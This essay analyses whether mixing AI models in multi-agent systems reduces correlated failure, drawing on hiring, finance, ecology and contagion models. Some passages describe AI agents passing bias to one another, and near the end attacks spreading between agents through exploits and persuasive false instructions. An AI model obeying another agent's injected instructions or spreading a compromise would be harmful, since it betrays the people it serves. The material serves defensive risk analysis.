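| Independent failures | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |
| About half of each model's failures shared | 0.5% | 5.4% |
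| Copies that always fail together | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is 0.1 in every row. Variety changes only how the failures are grouped, replacing rare failures of the whole population with more frequent failures of single members. Whether that is an improvement depends on the job.

Varied models are clearly better when the agents check one another's work and a single correct answer is enough. In the fraud case, one detector that read the suspicious messages correctly could have raised the alarm. But if ten agents each hold the password to the same customer database, any one of them can expose it by giving the password away, and an attacker who can try each agent in turn only has to succeed with the weakest. Such a leak is nearly ten times as likely with ten independent models as with ten copies of one model.

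The hiring experiment by Ganesh and colleagues shows that one faulty member can bias the others in its group. The researchers instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers withdrew the instruction.

Many harms fall between these extremes because the losses add up. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the capital that a firm would need to cover its agents' financial losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent, but $782 if they all share a base model. These figures come from the paper's assumptions rather than recorded losses, but they show why a bank, which has to survive its worst days, could value variety even if its average loss stayed the same.

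Variety can also raise the average loss. If the best available model fails 1% of the time and the alternatives fail 3%, replacing nine of ten copies with alternatives raises the expected number of failures from 0.1 to 0.28. In another hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did best with the latest models, which shared more errors than randomly chosen models but were also more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether joint rejection is the harm that matters in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, questions why being screened out everywhere should matter beyond failing to get a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, varied models change who gets them more than how many people do. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured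 applicants had several offers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms sharing a hiring algorithm can make worse decisions overall than if each used its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm and there is no joint breakdown. Suppose the firms hire in turn from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up. If the second firm makes its own assessment, it adds new information and may spot someone whom the first ranking undervalued. This supports using varied methods, but the benefit comes from the extra information rather than from protection against correlated failure.

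### Does the risk fall exponentially?

Zenil's group makes a much stronger claim about safety, that the probability of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. The claim appears in the 2025 preprint and again in the *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. The group assumes that the agents are independent and have "orthogonal objectives", meaning unrelated goals. If each agent turns harmful with probability p, the probability that all n of them do is pⁿ. For ten agents at 1% each, that is the 10⁻²⁰ in the table.

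Unrelated goals are not enough to make agents independent. The same malicious web page may deceive both an agent tasked with protecting forests and one tasked with maximising profit if they run on similar models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the models in their experiment behaved alike. Even a small common cause makes joint failure far more likely. If one failure in a thousand came from something that affected every agent, the chance of all ten failing would be about 1 in 100,000 instead of 10⁻²⁰, and adding agents would barely reduce it.

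Even if the agents fail independently, pⁿ gives only the probability that all of them turn harmful. The chance that at least one does rises with the number of agents, from 1% for a single agent to 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The group answers that other agents would hold the harmful one in check. That may be possible, but it depends on whether they notice in time and have the means to stop it, and pⁿ doesn't account for either condition.

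Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested something else in their experiment. They ran debates on ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set, commercial models argued with a human who tried to provoke them. In the other, openly available models argued among themselves, two of which had been told to be subversive. The researchers tracked changes of opinion, emotional tone and the number of distinct clusters of meaning. The open models produced more than twelve clusters, while the commercial models stayed within a narrower range and seldom changed their positions.

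The researchers interpreted the wider range of opinion as a sign of resilience. But by their index of opinion stability, the more diverse group was less stable, and its members often shifted under the influence of the subversive agents. The difference between the groups may also be partly due to the provocateurs, since one group faced a human and the other faced two artificial ones. The researchers did not estimate how often agents would cause harm together, or how that probability would change as the number of agents grew.

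## Whether mixing models steadies agents that affect one another

The case for mixed models also assumes that mixing them does not make the interactions between agents less stable. The formula for the variance of an average cannot test this assumption, because it uses each component's fluctuations as a fixed input. Agents that read one another's work, or compete for the same resource, change one another's behaviour. May's theorem deals with this kind of system, but it does not by itself show that using more kinds of model would make it less stable.

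### What May's condition would need

May's limit, σ√(SC) < 1, applies to small departures from an equilibrium, which *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls a "hypothetical fixed point". To apply the limit to AI agents, an engineer would need a number that describes each agent's behaviour, such as the share of refund requests it approves, and a steady state in which these numbers stop changing. Many deployments may have no such steady state, because the tasks keep changing and developers keep replacing the models.

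The engineer would also need to know how quickly each agent recovers on its own. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives this self-damping a general strength d, where May used 1, so the stability condition becomes σ√(SC) < d. An agent that starts every task from the same instructions should have strong self-damping, because a mistake in one task does not carry over to the next. An agent that saves its conclusions and rereads them the next day should have much less. Finally, the engineer would need to measure how much a small change in one agent's behaviour changes another's, and in which direction.

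Nobody appears to have measured all of this in a population of AI agents. Even with the measurements, May's formula would not imply that mixing models is destabilising. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which takes input from about ten others. S is 100 and C is 0.1 whether the agents run on one model or on ten, so σ has to stay below about 0.32 for stability. Mixing models matters only if it changes how strongly the agents affect one another or how quickly they recover. It could push σ over the limit, say from 0.30 to 0.35, if different models misinterpret one another's output, or lower σ if they respond less to one another.

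May also assumed that an influence is as likely to push one way as the other. Agents that copy or defer to one another mostly push in the same direction, so their influences do not cancel, and the formula uses the number of partners instead of its square root. With ten partners and self-damping of 1, each influence must then stay below 0.1 instead of about 0.32. A population of agents that imitate one another could therefore be much less stable than May's random community.

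An engineer who had measured every influence between the agents could tell whether the system is stable from the eigenvalues of the real matrix, and would not need May's random one. Thorne proposes another test for a particular system, which is to find a single measure of the total disturbance that is certain to keep shrinking.

### When every bank diversifies

May later applied ecology to banks with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports their 2011 argument that when banks all do the same thing, each can reduce its own risk while making a collapse of the whole system more likely. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, individual banks had diversified by adopting new financial products, but many had adopted the same ones.

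Suppose two banks can invest in housing loans or shipping loans. Returns on the two are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, and a bank fails if its total loss is more than twice the standard deviation of the return on one kind of loan. If one bank holds only housing loans and the other only shipping loans, each fails 2.3% of the time, and both fail together 0.05% of the time. If each bank puts half its money into each kind of loan, gains on one often offset losses on the other, and a bank's chance of failing drops from 2.3% to 0.23%. But the two banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together, and the chance of losing both rises from 0.05% to 0.23%.

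The same could happen with AI agents if ten companies each protect themselves by combining the same three leading models. Whatever defeated one company's combination would defeat all ten, because the companies would be alike despite the variety within each. A regulator concerned about the whole industry would want the companies to use different combinations.

### Competing for limited capacity

Some agents affect one another by using up what the others need. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for a resource that could serve between one and six of them, as when electric cars share a few charging points. In each round, every agent either asked for access or held back. If the requests fitted within capacity, the agents that asked gained a point and the others lost one. If too many asked, those that asked lost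 a point and the others gained one.

The agents ran on small, old language models. Each model was given the number of agents that had asked in each recent round and predicted the next number. A program turned this prediction into the chance that demand would stay within capacity. An adjustable trait determined how each agent used the forecast. If the forecast gave an 80% chance of free capacity, a pure follower asked with probability 0.8 and a pure contrarian with probability 0.2. In the versions with learning, agents adjusted this trait as they won and lost.

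Johnson compared a group of different models that could learn with a baseline of identical agents that could not. When the resource had room for at least four of the seven agents, the mixed group overloaded it less often than the baseline, and with room for five or more, it almost never overloaded it. With room for three or fewer, the mixed group overloaded it more often than the baseline. Johnson concluded that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software.

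That advice does not follow for a real monoculture, because the baseline agents acted independently and so lacked the correlation that defines one. Johnson calculated their results instead of running copies of a model, and set each agent's chance of asking to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With two places and seven agents, each asks with probability 2/7, and too many ask in about 32% of rounds. The baseline agents' chance of asking also depends on the capacity and group size, neither of which the other agents knew.

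Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, explain why this matters. Agents can safely share a random rule if each applies it independently, but agents that reason alike from the same history tend to act together. In a similar game with three or four commercial models, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Coin-flippers would have done so in 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up. (The gap between larger and smaller models is less reliable, since other settings also varied between the runs.)

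A fairer test of diversity compares identical and different models when both can learn. Johnson calculated that identical agents with learning would do worst under scarcity, because all seven could herd together. Among agents that learn, using different models therefore reduced overload even when capacity was scarce. This compares a calculated result for identical agents with an experimental result for mixed ones, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

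The origin of the models also mattered less than how the agents used their forecasts. In one version, agents could sense which others behaved like them, and they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. This limited how many could act together, much as May's separate blocks limit how far a disturbance can travel. Overload under scarcity fell by about 12 percentage points. The agents sorted themselves by their tendency to follow or oppose the forecast, a difference ecologists would recognise as response diversity. One model regularly joined a group from another family instead of joining its own sibling.

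Varied behaviour helps in Johnson's game because agents gain by doing what most others do not, but other tasks reward agreement. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 16 language models on questions such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. When rewarded for matching a partner, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, against 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. Two agents picking letters at random would agree about 3.8% of the time (1 in 26).

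Pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies of the same model, both when the task rewarded matching and when it rewarded differing. Mixing models should therefore help delivery robots that need to spread out across charging points, but hinder robots that have to settle on the same side of a corridor. Making the models' word choices more random similarly improved results when the task rewarded differing and worsened them when it rewarded matching. Each agent chose without seeing its partner's earlier answers, so the experiment measures how alike agents are at the start, not whether they would settle into a stable pattern.

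### Models that train on one another's text

Models can also affect one another more slowly, because text written by one may become training data for the next. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether several models withstand such training better than one. They split a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text.

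The single model did best at first, when it was the only one trained on all the original text. Its perplexity then rose quickly, while the sixteen models started badly and improved. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. In an experiment with twenty rounds, the best number of models was still rising after the tenth. The advantage of several models grew when Hodel and West used larger models, and it persisted when they replaced a tenth of the generated text in each round with original text.

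The models differed only because Hodel and West had divided the data among them. Each of the sixteen models trained on a sixteenth as much text per round as the single model, so it may have drifted more slowly for that reason alone, and not because dissimilar models corrected one another's errors, as Hodel and West had expected. Four companies that each train on most of the internet would not divide the data this way. In addition, perplexity measures quality, not return to equilibrium or low variation over time. The result is good evidence that the best number of models depends on how many rounds of retraining one looks ahead, but it is little evidence about whether a mixed population of deployed agents would be stable.

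### Whether preferences spread further between different models

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, came closer to measuring a matrix of influences between agents, and concluded that mixing models can make preferences spread further. Three agents worked on tasks such as writing code and summarising text, using five strategies, including reasoning step by step and citing evidence. In each round, one agent wrote two answers with different strategies and another chose the better one. The writer then increased the weight of the winning strategy by 8% and cut that of the losing one by 4%. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had changed relative to their original size, and treated this as the judge's influence on the writer.

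Liu summarised each matrix by its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It was 1.391 for three copies of a DeepSeek model and 1.296 for a group made up of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. By this measure, preferences spread slightly less in the mixed group. Liu reached the opposite conclusion partly by comparing copies in a chain, where each agent judged only the next, with a mixed group in which every agent influenced every other. The other evidence was Liu's earlier study, which found stronger influence between two different models.

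The prompts make the comparison harder to interpret. In both groups, one agent was told to favour step-by-step answers, another was told to favour evidence, and the third had neutral instructions. In the mixed group, each set of instructions went to a different model, so an agent's influence could come from its model or its prompt. When Liu gave all three models neutral instructions, the spectral radius rose by about 0.2 to 1.498. That rise is twice the gap between the same-model and mixed groups. But Liu ran this test only once and reports no matching test with three copies of one model, so the effect of mixing models under neutral instructions is unknown.

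A more serious problem is that coin flips produced about as much apparent influence as real judges. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the weights moved by an average of 0.169, compared with 0.149 for the real judges in the mixed group, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.589). Liu replied that the coin-flip matrix had a spectral radius of only 1.19. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average influence, because with three agents the spectral radius is usually about one plus twice that average, or 1.34 here.

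Liu's method also leaves out two things that May's condition needs: self-damping and the sign of each influence. It has no self-damping because it assumes that an agent left alone keeps its current preferences indefinitely. Any mutual influence, however weak, then raises the spectral radius above 1, where the theory predicts that preferences will spread out of control. Liu acknowledges that the threshold is therefore crossed almost by definition. The sign is lost because the method measures influence as a distance, which is positive even if a judge drives the writer away from the judge's own preference.

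### Shared faults, imitation and contagion

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze shared weaknesses and mutual influence mathematically. Their parameters are illustrative, so the results show what follows from the assumptions and do not estimate any real system's risk.

They start with agents that share a model but do not influence one another. Suppose that in 3% of cases a shared fault costs every agent one unit, and that each agent also has separate losses averaging 0.15 units. The average loss is 0.18 units per agent. A bank supervisor, however, would want to know the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In a very large fleet, the separate losses even out at 0.15 units per agent. The shared fault is present in three fifths of the worst cases, so the average loss in those cases is

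(0.03 / 0.05) × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75.

Adding agents cannot reduce this figure below 0.75. The shared fault acts like the common part of a fluctuation, which averaging does not reduce.

Nagaraj and Lee then let each agent add a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to its own. This raises the average, which in turn raises each agent's loss again. The successive effects add up to

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

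With λ = 0.5, every average doubles, and the loss in the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.75 to 1.5. As λ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. If there is no shared fault and λ stays constant, imitation raises the average loss of a very large fleet but does not make its worst cases any worse than its average.

The result changes if agents defer to one another more under stress. Suppose that every agent runs on a different model and has only separate losses of 0.15, but that λ rises from 0.2 in normal conditions to 0.6 in a crisis. The average loss then rises from about 0.19 to 0.375. If crises occur 3% of the time, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.30, however large the fleet. Mixing models does not remove this risk, because the agents' losses rise together when they all imitate one another more. Dividing the agents into groups that face independent conditions would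 reduce it, though a market-wide crisis would still affect every group.

Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that λ rises under stress a conjecture. The closest evidence they cite is from experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), which gave language models a herding test previously run on finance professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Models told to maximise profit were more willing to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. Nobody has yet run the same test under stress, for instance with tight deadlines or conflicting information.

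Agents can also infect one another, as when an attacker uses one compromised agent to break into the next. If each agent has c links on average and an attack passes along a link with probability q, one compromised agent compromises about cq others. An attack dies out if cq is below 1, but above 1 it can reach a large share S of the fleet, given by

S = 1 − e^(−cqS).

If each agent has ten links and a 15% chance of passing an attack along each link, cq is 1.5 and a large outbreak reaches about 58% of the agents. If mixing models halves that chance, because the attack works on only some of the models, cq falls to 0.75 and the attack dies out. This is the clearest way that mixing models could steady agents that affect one another.

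Mixing models helps less if a compromised agent can also persuade others. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an exploit written for one model may fail on another, but a plausible false instruction may deceive many different models because it is written for the task. Suppose each compromised agent would, on average, infect 0.8 others through technical flaws and persuade another 0.4. If every agent it reaches can spread the attack by both routes, each compromises 1.2 others in total, and a large outbreak can reach about 31% of the fleet. If persuaded agents can spread the attack only by persuasion, it still dies out. Restricting which agents can instruct which others would limit persuasion whatever models they run on.
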